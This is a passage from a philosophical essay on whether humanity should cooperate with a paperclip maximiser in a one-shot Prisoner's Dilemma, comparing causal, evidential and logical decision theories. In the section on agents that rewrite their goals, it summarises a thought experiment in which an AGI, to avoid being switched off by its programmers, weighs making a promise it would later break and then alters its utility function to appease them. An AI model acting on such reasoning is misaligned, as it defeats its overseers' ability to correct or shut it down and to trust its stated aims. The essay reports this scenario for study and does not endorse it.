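One commenter replied that the Ultimatum Game is hard because each player's strategy depends on the other's, not because of utility functions, and that anyone who wants fairness in the utility function can put it there. The essay's author answered that people can act without first resolving this circular dependence, and that their actions reflect values beyond those in the utility function.

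I think both sides have a point, but about different values. A utility function can include a dislike of betraying people if we describe outcomes finely enough to distinguish saving three billion people by betrayal from saving three billion honestly. A comment on Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* takes this view of real people, who care about integrity, doing the right thing and punishing unfair offers. But the payoffs may then stop forming a Prisoner's Dilemma, as happened in Dennett's case.

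If a sense of fairness only comes into play once the utilities are fixed, it has to be part of the algorithm A. Values and procedure then stay formally separate, but the procedure becomes more human. If people cooperate with the maximiser because an even-handed solution seems to them the obvious one, the maximiser mirrors them only if even-handed solutions also seem obvious to it.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

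Changing either an agent's utility function or its decision procedure can make it cooperate, as an example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) shows. Twinky and her clone get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a function that other systems may also compute. Under FDT, Twinky stays selfish but follows a procedure that makes her stay silent. Schwarz would instead have her keep causal decision theory and care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. Silence is then never worse than confessing, because their combined sentence is two years instead of ten if the clone stays silent, and ten years either way if the clone confesses.

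In 2022 a commenter objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, leaving no standard for evaluating decision theories. The objection is fair if the change is meant to solve the original problem, because an altruistic Twinky faces different payoffs. But someone who only saw Twinky stay silent couldn't tell whether she was a selfish follower of FDT or an altruistic follower of causal decision theory.

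Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat an agent as a *planner* (A) combined with a *reward* (the utility function). Together these produce a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. Many planner-reward pairs produce the same policy, so an observer who knows the whole policy still can't work out which pair produced it. For example, if humanity defects, it may want to save as many lives as possible and pick the dominant action. Or it may want to save as few as possible, in which case cooperating is dominant, and reliably pick the worse action. A third planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour, so it fits any reward.

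Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't reject all the perverse pairs as needlessly complicated, because some of them are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. To choose between the pairs, an observer needs further assumptions about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn by observation that a human and a maximiser have the same planner and different rewards. It is less serious for the mirror argument itself, which we can restate without splitting the agents at all. Let π_H be humanity's policy and π_M the maximiser's. The two mirror each other if, for every situation s,

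π_M(ρ(s)) = ρ(π_H(s)).

If this holds, humanity's choices correspond to the maximiser's whether humanity is a competent saver of lives or an incompetent destroyer of them. When someone has written an agent as a program with a separate slot for its goal, like the pseudocode above, we can read the intended split between values and algorithm from the code. We can't do this with human brains, which have no labelled slot for a goal.

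### Shortcuts learned from a goal

The pseudocode examines every outcome, which is easy because there are only four. Real agents mostly can't calculate like this. MacAskill says that he doesn't use any of the standard decision theories and almost always relies on rough heuristics, because his brain couldn't handle the calculations. He compares this to chess, where players try to achieve checkmate by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

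Rules like that depend on the goal. Someone playing a version of chess where the aim is to lose all your pieces would need quite different ones. An agent that has always tried to help people will have learned shortcuts about trust, reputation and reading faces, while one that has always made paperclips will have learned shortcuts about working with wire. If these shortcuts are part of the procedure, changing only the goal would leave the agent with habits that don't suit its new goal.

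The best reply is that two agents can share a learning process even if they have learned different rules. Let L be such a process, which takes a utility function and a history of experience and returns a set of heuristics. If L does not depend on how things are named, corresponding goals and histories will produce corresponding heuristics. This preserves the separation between values and algorithm, but the renaming now has to match the agents' entire histories as well as the current game. The maximiser would need to have learned a counterpart to every lesson humanity learned by dealing with other people.

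Heuristics can matter even in a game with only four outcomes, though probably less for reading the payoff table than for deciding how to think about the other player. Hofstadter's friends all understood the payoffs but disagreed about whether to treat the others' choices as fixed. People fall back on habits of thought to answer that kind of question.

### Agents that rewrite their goals

So far A has taken the utility function as given. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence that chooses its own. It starts as a paperclip maximiser, reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but it would break the promise once it was safe, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites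 its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which any such pairing is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which there is some environment where each pairing is possible. They offer agents that rewrite their own goals as a counterexample to the strong version only. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please anyone and can keep its goal. But where many equally advanced agents compete and any small disadvantage is fatal, they expect each agent to give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one that influences its rivals. An agent's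 goal would then depend on its intelligence and on the other agents around it.

We can answer this by tracking the agent's values over time. At each moment the agent has a current utility function, which it uses to decide whether to adopt another. Rewriting its utility function is then one more action that A can return. This fits Miller and colleagues' rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current one. In their example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each comes to value both goods equally. A more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war. Both adopt its goal because, by their new standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although it judged each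 change an improvement at the time.

In Yudkowsky's game, the maximiser has little reason to rewrite its utility function. Miller and colleagues say that other agents won't respond to a new utility function unless they can at least partly observe it, and humanity cannot observe the maximiser's goals. If the players could visibly rewrite their goals before playing, they might escape the dilemma by coming to want the same things, as the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers did.

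A few goals can't be cleanly separated from the algorithm. Miller and colleagues mention Bostrom's exception to his thesis, a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid. That goal is about A itself, so an agent that achieves it will stop running A. But the mirror argument requires only two separable goals, and the two it uses, lives and paperclips, aren't about how to reason.

The orthogonality thesis wouldn't establish the mirror argument even if the thesis's strong version were true. Under the thesis, agents with different goals can be equally intelligent, but equally intelligent agents can still reason differently.

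### When are two algorithms the same?

The strictest test for "the same algorithm" is identical source code. Two copies of a program pass it, but a program and its translation into another programming language don't, even if they always make the same choices. The test also depends on where the goals are stored. A paperclip maximiser fails if the word "paperclips" appears in its code, but may pass if the code reads its goal from a separate file.

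Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser test, in which the route from input to output doesn't matter. They imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that differ in design but give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Levinstein and Soares add, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that all instances of a function vary together in the hypothetical scenarios an FDT agent considers.

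The outputs have to agree over a range of inputs, though, not just in one game. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it picks C over D, as a superrational player would. If we relabel cooperation "Z", the superrational player still cooperates but the alphabetical rule defects.

For players with different values, the useful test of symmetry is whether a consistent renaming turns one player's behaviour into the other's across all relevant inputs. The result is the same whether the goals are inputs to the algorithm or built into it. If they are inputs, humanity and the maximiser apply the same function to two corresponding inputs. If they are built in, the players compute different functions that correspond under the renaming.

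MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative, so the algorithms differ. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. The physical processes don't settle which description is right. Since FDT treats systems that run the agent's algorithm differently from systems that merely correlate with it, MacAskill concludes that its advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

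He expects most accounts of physical computation to make things worse, because they allow a single process to run many algorithms at once under different interpretations. For example, part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to an agent's decision algorithm. An FDT agent imagining a different choice would then have to imagine a different economy too.

Abram Demski, who works on this family of decision theories and commented on a draft of the essay, agrees that a successful account mustn't have that consequence and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks other questions also depend on facts about which computations are running. He believes, for example, that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations in its brain, so someone who denies such facts must also give up that view of the mind. He adds that Bayesians already accept subjective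 probabilities in decision problems, so an agent's view of what depends on its algorithm could be subjective too, though he admits that less indeterminacy would be better.

A more direct reply is that anyone who sees one calculator's answer can work out the other's, whichever way we read the minus sign. This is enough for a player who only wants to predict the other's choice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection to FDT's distinction between shared algorithms and mere correlations.

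The game also limits how we can interpret the players. Readers can decide what a minus sign on a screen means, but defecting deprives the other side of lives or paperclips however we interpret it. So we can't make a cooperator and a defector match by reinterpreting the maximiser's defection as cooperation. The payoffs fix which of one player's actions corresponds to which of the other's, but they leave open how to interpret the processing that leads to the action, including which internal states represent a goal.

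That gap matters more for humanity and the maximiser than for exact copies. Any interpretation of one copy applies equally to the other, so the two come out running the same algorithm. For players with different values, we have to read one player's internal states as being about lives and the other's as being about paperclips. A sceptic can ask why we chose that reading over one on which their algorithms differ. The best defence is to fix the renaming using some situations and then check whether it predicts the players' choices in others, since a reading invented to produce a match would probably fail.

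Schwarz has a different objection to FDT, which would remain even if everyone agreed about which systems run which algorithms. An agent following FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it does. That is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, and Schwarz says we have no good models of how to reason from an impossible supposition. For example, he asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in one decision problem should hold FDT's output in another fixed.

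Exact copies with identical inputs can avoid this last question, because there is only one output to suppose. Humanity and the maximiser can't, because x_H and x_M are different inputs. When humanity supposes that A returns "cooperate" for x_H, it must also decide what to suppose about x_M. If it holds fixed the fact that A ignores names and scales, then A must return "cooperate" for x_M too. If it instead holds fixed whatever A actually returns for x_M, the maximiser's choice doesn't change, and the dominance argument for defecting applies again. Demski points to simplified models in which an agent's alternatives are well defined despite the impossibility, but he accepts that FDT has no general account of what to hold fixed.

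## Does running the same reasoning give a player a reason to cooperate?

Even if humanity and the paperclip maximiser are bound to make the same choice, they could both cooperate (C, C) or both defect (D, D).

Even if both players will make the same choice, we need a further premise to conclude that they should cooperate, about how a player should treat the other's choice when she compares her options. Hofstadter has her suppose that it would change with hers, while in the dominance argument she treats it as fixed.

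Decision theories differ on this question. In the table below, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The variable x is the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating, regardless of what she does herself. The variable m is the *match probability*, the probability, given her own choice, that the other player makes the same one.

| Theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
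|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 2x | 1 + 2x | Defect, whatever x is |
| Evidential decision theory | 2m | 3 − 2m | Cooperate if m is above 3/4 |
| Logical decision theories, if one computation produces both choices | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. The standard test case for CDT is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. CDT agents take both boxes, because nothing they do now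 can affect what is in the opaque one.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take or leave $1,000, and leaving it gives the other prisoner $1 million. A lone defector gets $1,001,000, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each prisoner therefore gets his million if and only if the other leaves the thousand, and he cannot influence the other's choice.

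The only remaining difference is that a Newcomb player's million depends on a prediction, while a prisoner's depends on his partner's choice. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process is a simulation, in which we put a replica of the player in a replica of his situation and see what it does. The easiest replica of a prisoner to find is another person in the same predicament, such as his partner.

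For Lewis, a replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. It may resemble the original only through some complicated isomorphism. A paperclip maximiser whose reasoning about paperclips mirrors ours about lives could fit this description. The likeness doesn't have to come from shared rationality, since two people can be prone to the same irrationality.

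Lewis would still defect against any replica, however exact, even if he were certain that they would choose alike. He accepts that prisoners who leave the thousand will probably get their million. But a prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, so he is always $1,000 better off taking the thousand. A CDT agent therefore defects against a paperclip maximiser for the same reason she defects against her own duplicate, and it makes no difference to her whether the other player shares her values.

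Critics of causal decision theory point out that agents who leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem tend to end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. That answer is less convincing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no predictor and each cooperator benefits from the other's cooperation.

Another criticism concerns the probabilities that CDT agents use. In an example from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a CDT agent has seen the predictor fill the opaque box on 63 of 100 occasions and infers that there is a 63% chance it is full now. He is then offered a third option of taking both boxes and betting $100, at five to one, that the opaque box is full. The bet looks excellent at those odds, but the predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses his stake. A player who defects while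 betting that her twin will cooperate makes the same mistake. CDT agents can avoid it by taking their own intentions into account before they bet. A player who notices that she is about to defect will expect her twin to defect too, so she will turn down the bet, but she will still defect.

CDT agents have a reason to commit early. Yudkowsky notes that if a CDT agent could irrevocably resolve, before the predictor examined him, to take only the opaque box, he would do so, because his resolution would cause the predictor to fill it. Similarly, a CDT agent about to be copied, who didn't know which of the two she would turn out to be, would have a causal reason to resolve to cooperate, since both copies would inherit the resolution. But humanity and the maximiser come from different universes and have no common ancestor who could have made that resolution for them both.

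### Choosing by the news

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Her cooperation is good news if it is evidence that the other player will cooperate, even if it doesn't cause the other player to do so.

To see how likely a match has to be, suppose the match probability m is the same whichever act she chooses. If she cooperates, she gets R with probability m and S otherwise. If she defects, she gets P with probability m and T otherwise. Cooperating is better when

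mR + (1 − m)S > mP + (1 − m)T.

Collecting the terms gives m(R − P) > (1 − m)(T − S), and therefore

m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. Hofstadter's dollar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 5/7, about 71%. Raising the temptation to 10, with the other payoffs at 2, 1 and 0, gives 10/11, about 91%. The threshold is always above one half because R − P is smaller than T − S. Rescaling a player's utilities doesn't affect it, because it depends only on the ratio between these two differences.

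This makes EDT well suited to players with different values. The formula uses only a player's own payoffs and the probability of a match, so humanity can apply it without comparing lives with paperclips. The maximiser can do the same, although its threshold will differ if its utilities are spaced differently.

In Lewis's version, the threshold for the replica's reliability is only 50.05%, because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. Even a poor replica could be reliable enough for evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to lead to different choices. Below the threshold, Lewis says, defecting is rational on either theory.

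Lewis doesn't assume that a match is equally likely after both acts. He averages the two match probabilities and compares the average with the threshold. This works in his version because defecting gains the same amount whatever the other prisoner does. In general, if m_C is the probability of a match given cooperation and m_D the probability given defection, cooperating is better when

m_C(R − S) + m_D(T − P) > T − S.

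With payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, this becomes 2m_C + 9m_D > 10. If m_C is 0.8 and m_D is 1, the left side is 10.6 and an EDT agent cooperates. If we swap the two probabilities, the left side is 9.2 and she defects, even though the average of the two probabilities is still 0.9. Because the temptation payoff is so large, the probability that the other player matches a defection matters more than the probability that he matches cooperation.

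A record of players usually making the same choice is not enough to show that the threshold has been met. Suppose 90% of people defect and their choices are independent. Two people picked at random will then match 82% of the time, which is above the threshold of 3/4. But a person who cooperates has only a 10% chance of meeting another cooperator. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she can expect 0.2 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. She needs to know how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if she does.

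The best-known objection to EDT is that a correlation can be a bad guide to action. In Yudkowsky's version of the example, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and gum lowers the risk of death. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing is therefore the sensible choice for everyone, but a simple EDT agent avoids gum because chewing suggests that the chewer has the gene.

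Some evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence: a person who feels the urge to chew already has evidence that she carries the gene, and actually chewing gives her no more. But its proponents believe that it also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so using it to answer the gum example may remove EDT's reason to cooperate with a twin. A defender of cooperation needs to explain why another player's choice is different from a gene.

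### Settling what a computation returns

Logical decision theories provide such an explanation. Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. Someone knows the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows the first number, and $1 for the same bet on the Neptunian calculator showing the second. But she wouldn't pay even 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen.

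Even if an observer had inspected both calculators down to the last transistor, her uncertainties about their displays wouldn't be independent, because she still wouldn't know the result of the calculation they share. If she knew everything about the state of two dice before a throw, however, seeing how one landed would tell her nothing more about the other. To represent the calculators' shared result, Yudkowsky adds it to the causal diagram as a separate node with an arrow to each display. The node represents what an observer of one display can infer about the other, and he doesn't claim that the number physically causes what the displays show.

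An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) includes herself in the diagram in the same way. She represents her decision as the output of a computation, with an arrow to every place where that computation runs. For each possible output, she works out how good the world would be if the computation returned it, and returns the best one. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same computation, returning "cooperate" gives her R and returning "defect" gives her P, so she cooperates.

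A CDT agent considers what would happen if she defected and her twin cooperated. To a TDT agent, that is like supposing that 678 × 987 has different answers in different places, so she cooperates with her twin. She still chews the gum in the gum example, because whether she has the gene doesn't depend on what her computation returns.

But she doesn't cooperate with everyone. If she knows the other player follows CDT and will defect whatever her computation returns, she compares S with P and defects too.

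In the paper's abstract, Yudkowsky claims that TDT formalises Hofstadter's superrationality and can, under certain circumstances, lead to mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma. But none of the paper's thirteen section titles mentions the game, and the passage closest to our question is about chewing gum. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum to maximise Mary's expected utility, and Norman asks the corresponding question about Norman. Yudkowsky says that these are in a sense the same computation, as we can see by replacing both names with "I".

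So TDT allows for players whose utilities depend on what happens to different people. But Mary and Norman still want the same kind of thing, and neither affects the other's result. To extend the example to humanity and the maximiser, we would have to rename the goods as well as the people.

In the paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes an *algorithm*, such as "multiply", from a *computation*, such as 678 × 987, which has all its inputs filled in. Running the same algorithm guarantees the same output only if the inputs are also the same. If humanity and the maximiser put different utility functions into one algorithm, they are running two different computations, which may have different outputs.

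Yudkowsky does allow two different computations to share a node in the diagram if each output of one implies a particular output of the other. The previous section's assumptions about renaming and rescaling meet this condition, because together they entail that the maximiser's action is the renamed version of humanity's. Another of his examples suggests an informal test. He imagines simulating an agent in a blue room to predict what it will do in a green room. The prediction should be good if the agent doesn't know that green is special, because the colour of the walls isn't a reason for choosing either way. Humanity can treat the maximiser's choice as settled along with its own if the difference between lives and paperclips is as irrelevant to their shared procedure as the colour of the walls is to the agent's.

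Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches a similar result without a causal diagram. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent with source code S considers what would logically follow from S giving one output instead of another. This includes effects on exact copies of S, on programs logically equivalent to S, and on programs that give the same output as S on only some inputs. So the outputs of humanity and the maximiser could be logically related even though their source code differs. To recognise the relation, a UDT agent relies on what the essay calls a mathematical intuition subroutine, and how to build one was an open problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the twins in the same way.

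A comment on the UDT essay describes a case where this reasoning is hard to apply. Two people each design an AI to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither AI sees the other's source code. Each designer gets her own AI's score. The commenter doesn't think it's irrational for people to defect in such a game, and infers that designers who would defect themselves should program their AIs to defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. If each designer suspects the other of adding the exception, the rest of the code the AIs share gives neither a reason to cooperate.

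### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating with a twin "the fallacy of the twins". In *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction* (2007), he accepts that two rational players in a symmetric game will make the same choice, and that the argument would be correct if the other player were a reflection in a mirror. But that game would have only one player, so it wouldn't be the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose independently.

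This is partly a disagreement about words. The twins are in separate rooms, neither can affect the other, and the payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. If a Prisoner's Dilemma also requires the two choices to be statistically independent, the twins are not playing one. But they still have to decide what to do, and changing the name of their situation doesn't help them decide.

Binmore has a better argument that doesn't depend on the definition. One of a player's two options must be irrational, and a rational opponent will choose rationally whatever she does, so she can't assume that he would follow her if she made the irrational choice. If cooperating were rational, a player who considered defecting should expect her opponent to cooperate anyway. Defecting would then give her T instead of R, so cooperating can't be the rational choice. If defecting is rational, a player who considers cooperating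 should expect her opponent to defect anyway. Cooperating would then give her S instead of P, so defecting is still the better choice.

The test treats a change in one player's choice as a slip that the other player wouldn't share. In Yudkowsky's example, a causal theorist makes the same assumption when proposing an experiment for Newcomb's problem. An outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button for taking only the opaque box. The player gets nothing, as CDT implies. Likewise, if an outside force made one twin cooperate, the other would still defect.

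A TDT agent can accept all of this, because she is asking what would follow if the reasoning she is now doing led to cooperation, not if a slip or a push did. The other player is going through the same reasoning. Yudkowsky admits that no experiment can decide between the theories, because they disagree about the consequences of acts that nobody performs. He argues that we should therefore imagine those consequences in whatever way leads to good results when we act on it. A causal theorist will answer that a way of imagining consequences can lead to good results without accurately describing what one's act would cause.

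The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green have examined reasoning of this kind under the name "symmetry arguments". Such an argument is much weaker if it shows only that the players will choose alike than if it shows that they couldn't choose differently from each other. Two commuters who hear the same forecast may both take an umbrella every wet morning. But if one forgot hers, the other would still have his, so their record of matching gives her no influence over whether he stays dry. By contrast, two working calculators given the same sum can't show different answers. Humanity needs to be related to the maximiser as the calculators are to each other, and a long record of matching choices wouldn't be enough to establish this.

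### Are both options open?

A player who deliberates has to regard both of her options as open. But the argument for cooperating assumes that rationality permits only one choice. If she already knows she will make that choice, it seems pointless to ask what would happen if she made the other. And if she could make either choice, it is hard to see why her twin couldn't choose differently from her.

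Yudkowsky replies that an option can be open to the player even if the outcome of her reasoning is already fixed. A deterministic procedure applied to a well-defined problem has only one possible output, so all but one of the choices she considers are logically impossible, but she doesn't know which one is possible until she has finished thinking. If she allows even a tiny chance that further thought will change her mind, she can still consider each option without contradicting anything she knows. The twins' choices are open in this sense, but not independently of each other, because she can already tell that identical computations can't give different answers.

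The charge also applies to the argument for defecting. A player who is certain that she is rational, and that rational players defect, can't consistently treat cooperation as open either. Any explanation of how she can consider an option she won't take is as available to the argument for cooperating as to the argument for defecting.

It may still seem odd to decide something that is already true. In 1974, Martin Gardner illustrated the problem with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the second contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player wins a million dollars if the number is prime, and the predictor has chosen a prime if and only if he expects her to leave the thousand dollars in the first box. Gardner remarked that nobody can make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that nobody can change her own decision either,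 if changing it means making it something other than what it turns out to be. He prefers to say that the player *determines* the outcome, because it depends on her reasoning even though it never changes.

### Equilibria that allow dependence

The theories so far start from one player's decision. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) instead tries to make cooperation rational by changing the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* lets their choices depend on each other. The players agree on a lottery over outcomes, each learns only her own part of the result, and neither can gain by departing from her part.

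A lottery of this kind doesn't support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who is assigned to cooperate gains by defecting, whatever the other player is assigned to do. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium.

Spohn keeps the correlation but changes the comparison. Let p be a probability distribution over the pairs of actions that two players, Ann and Bob, might choose. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every action a that Ann plays with positive probability and every alternative a′,

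Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where u is Ann's utility, each sum runs over Bob's actions b, and the same condition holds for Bob with his own utilities. When Ann considers a different action, she also changes her expectations about Bob to fit it.

Here is one such equilibrium for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
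| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Whether Ann cooperates or defects, there is a 3/4 chance that Bob does the same, and her expected payoff is 1.5 in both cases. The match probability is exactly at the EDT threshold, so she is willing to do either.

This equilibrium belongs to a family that runs from certain mutual defection to certain mutual cooperation. If each player cooperates with probability x, each has an expected payoff of 1 + x. In a second family, the players' expected payoffs add up to 3 and can be as unequal as 2 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and no other dependency equilibrium gives either player more.

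Spohn also proves that any pair of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like its outcome at least as much as that of some Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation meets this condition as long as each player prefers it (R) to mutual defection (P), even if the utilities of lives and paperclips are spaced quite differently.

If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's action given that she defects is undefined. Spohn's proof handles this by approaching certainty through a series of distributions in which every outcome has a nonzero probability. He puts nearly all the weight on mutual cooperation and nearly all the rest on mutual defection, so Bob almost certainly defects if Ann does. But one could also approach certain cooperation through distributions in which the players' rare defections are independent. Bob would then almost certainly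 cooperate even if Ann defected, and she would do better to defect. Spohn's definition requires only one suitable series, so the proof shows that cooperation is stable if the players' expectations depend on each other in the right way, but not that they do.

Spohn says he put his equilibria aside for years because he doubted that the idea made sense. Ann's choice seems to depend on Bob's and his on hers, although neither affects the other. Spohn answers that the two choices can have a common cause. Each player's action results from her own beliefs, desires and intentions, and something may have shaped these in both players together. A player can then maintain this connection and cooperate, or break it and defect.

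Spohn only sketches this answer, and the gum example raises a problem for it. The gene causes both gum chewing and abscesses, but that gives nobody a reason to avoid gum. Spohn therefore needs to explain why a player should maintain an entanglement with Bob when she has no reason to maintain one with a gene.

Spohn also discusses the simpler argument that players in the same situation must act in the same way and should therefore cooperate. He calls this the mirror principle and agrees with its conclusion, but finds it too quick, because mutual defection satisfies the principle just as well. However, his own theory also allows mutual defection, since every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The theory adds a definition of rational choice under which cooperation can be stable, and it doesn't require a symmetric game. To choose between the two equilibria, the players must still rely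 on their shared preference for mutual cooperation.

### When certain cooperation isn't best

As the earlier comparison of utility spacings showed, a large temptation can make certain cooperation the wrong choice even for a player who accepts that the other will mirror her. Both may do better by cooperating with some probability q, each using a separate coin or die. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player can expect 1 + q, so certain cooperation is still best. With payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, each can expect 1 + 8q − 7q². This is highest at q = 4/7, so superrational players would randomise, and each could expect 23/7, or about 3.3, compared with 2 from certain cooperation. Both cooperate with probability 16/49 and both defect with probability 9/49. In the remaining 24/49 of cases, one gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each player accepts the risk of getting nothing in return for an equal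 chance of getting 10.

A player might follow this plan until her coin tells her to cooperate and then have second thoughts. Her mirror image still cooperates with probability 4/7, so if she could defect alone, she could expect 43/7 (about 6.1) instead of 8/7 (about 1.1). But her decision to ignore the coin also comes from the reasoning they share. If both players ignore every instruction to cooperate, both always defect and get 1, which is less than 8/7. So a player who adopted the plan because of the mirror argument has the same reason to stick to it. A CDT agent would defect at this point, as she would have at the start.

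The plan also requires the players to randomize independently. Exact software copies might use the same pseudo-random number generator with the same starting value, in which case their "random" choices would always match. Each would get R with probability q and P otherwise, so certain cooperation would again be best, however large the temptation payoff. Agents who are less alike may therefore do better in this game than perfect copies, as long as they reason the same way and randomize independently.

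## Could a paperclip maximiser mirror a human's reasoning?

A human who met a paperclip maximiser would have to judge, with little evidence, whether it mirrored her reasoning. In Yudkowsky's story, people know what it wants but not how it thinks.

### Why capable reasoners might converge

One reason to expect mirroring is that the game is so simple. It has two actions and four outcomes, and there are two main ways to reason about them. A player can treat the other's choice as fixed and defect, or suppose that the two choices will match and cooperate. Which argument is right seems to be a question about reasoning, like whether a proof is valid, so the answer shouldn't depend on whether a player wants paperclips or lives. If one of the two arguments is sound, every sufficiently capable reasoner should come to accept it.

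Readers of Yudkowsky's essay were still arguing about this seven years after he published it. One held that once we convert lives and paperclips into utilities, a rational maximiser faces the same decision as we do, so Hofstadter's argument applies to both sides. Another asked him how surprised he would be if he cooperated with a powerful maximiser on these grounds and it defected. He admitted that he wouldn't be very surprised, but said this was because he wasn't fully certain of his own reasoning. A third pointed out that even if two rational players must make the same choice, it doesn't follow that they can both cooperate, so the first reader had assumed what he needed to prove.

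Capable reasoners might therefore converge on defection. But experts on these problems disagree. Hofstadter and Lewis both considered players who are certain to choose alike, and Hofstadter advised them to cooperate while Lewis advised them to defect.

Even if there is a right answer and the maximiser always finds it, a human may not. Suppose she finds it with probability h, and before thinking about the problem she considers either answer equally likely to be right. Whichever option she chooses, the maximiser's choice will then match hers with probability h. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she should cooperate under evidential decision theory (EDT) only if h is above 3/4. But if experts are split about evenly and only one side is right, the average expert's h is about one half. To justify cooperating under EDT, she would need a reason to think she reasons much better about this than they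 do.

### Where human choices come from

People's choices depend on feelings such as fairness and sympathy as well as on argument. Humans have these feelings because their ancestors lived in groups and depended on each other, and nothing in the maximiser's story suggests a similar past. If a human cooperates because betrayal feels wrong, her choice is some evidence about what other humans would do, but hardly any about what the maximiser would do.

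A commenter on LessWrong has suggested a useful way to divide a decision into four layers, from lowest to highest: evolved drives, habits learned from experience, conclusions reached by abstract reasoning, and predictions about the other player, including what that player predicts about oneself. A maximiser could plausibly share the abstract reasoning, but it has no obvious reason to share the drives and habits. How well a human and a maximiser match therefore depends on which layer decides the human's choice. Among Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel followed abstract reasoning and defected although he wanted to cooperate, while Daniel Dennett went by how he would feel afterwards.

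Human choices also depend on who the opponent is. In experiments, people tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. The earlier derivation of matching choices required a procedure that ignores names, which rules out one that treats humans and machines differently. The maximiser could still mirror the penalty by cooperating less with players unlike itself, but this shared feature would make both players less likely to cooperate.

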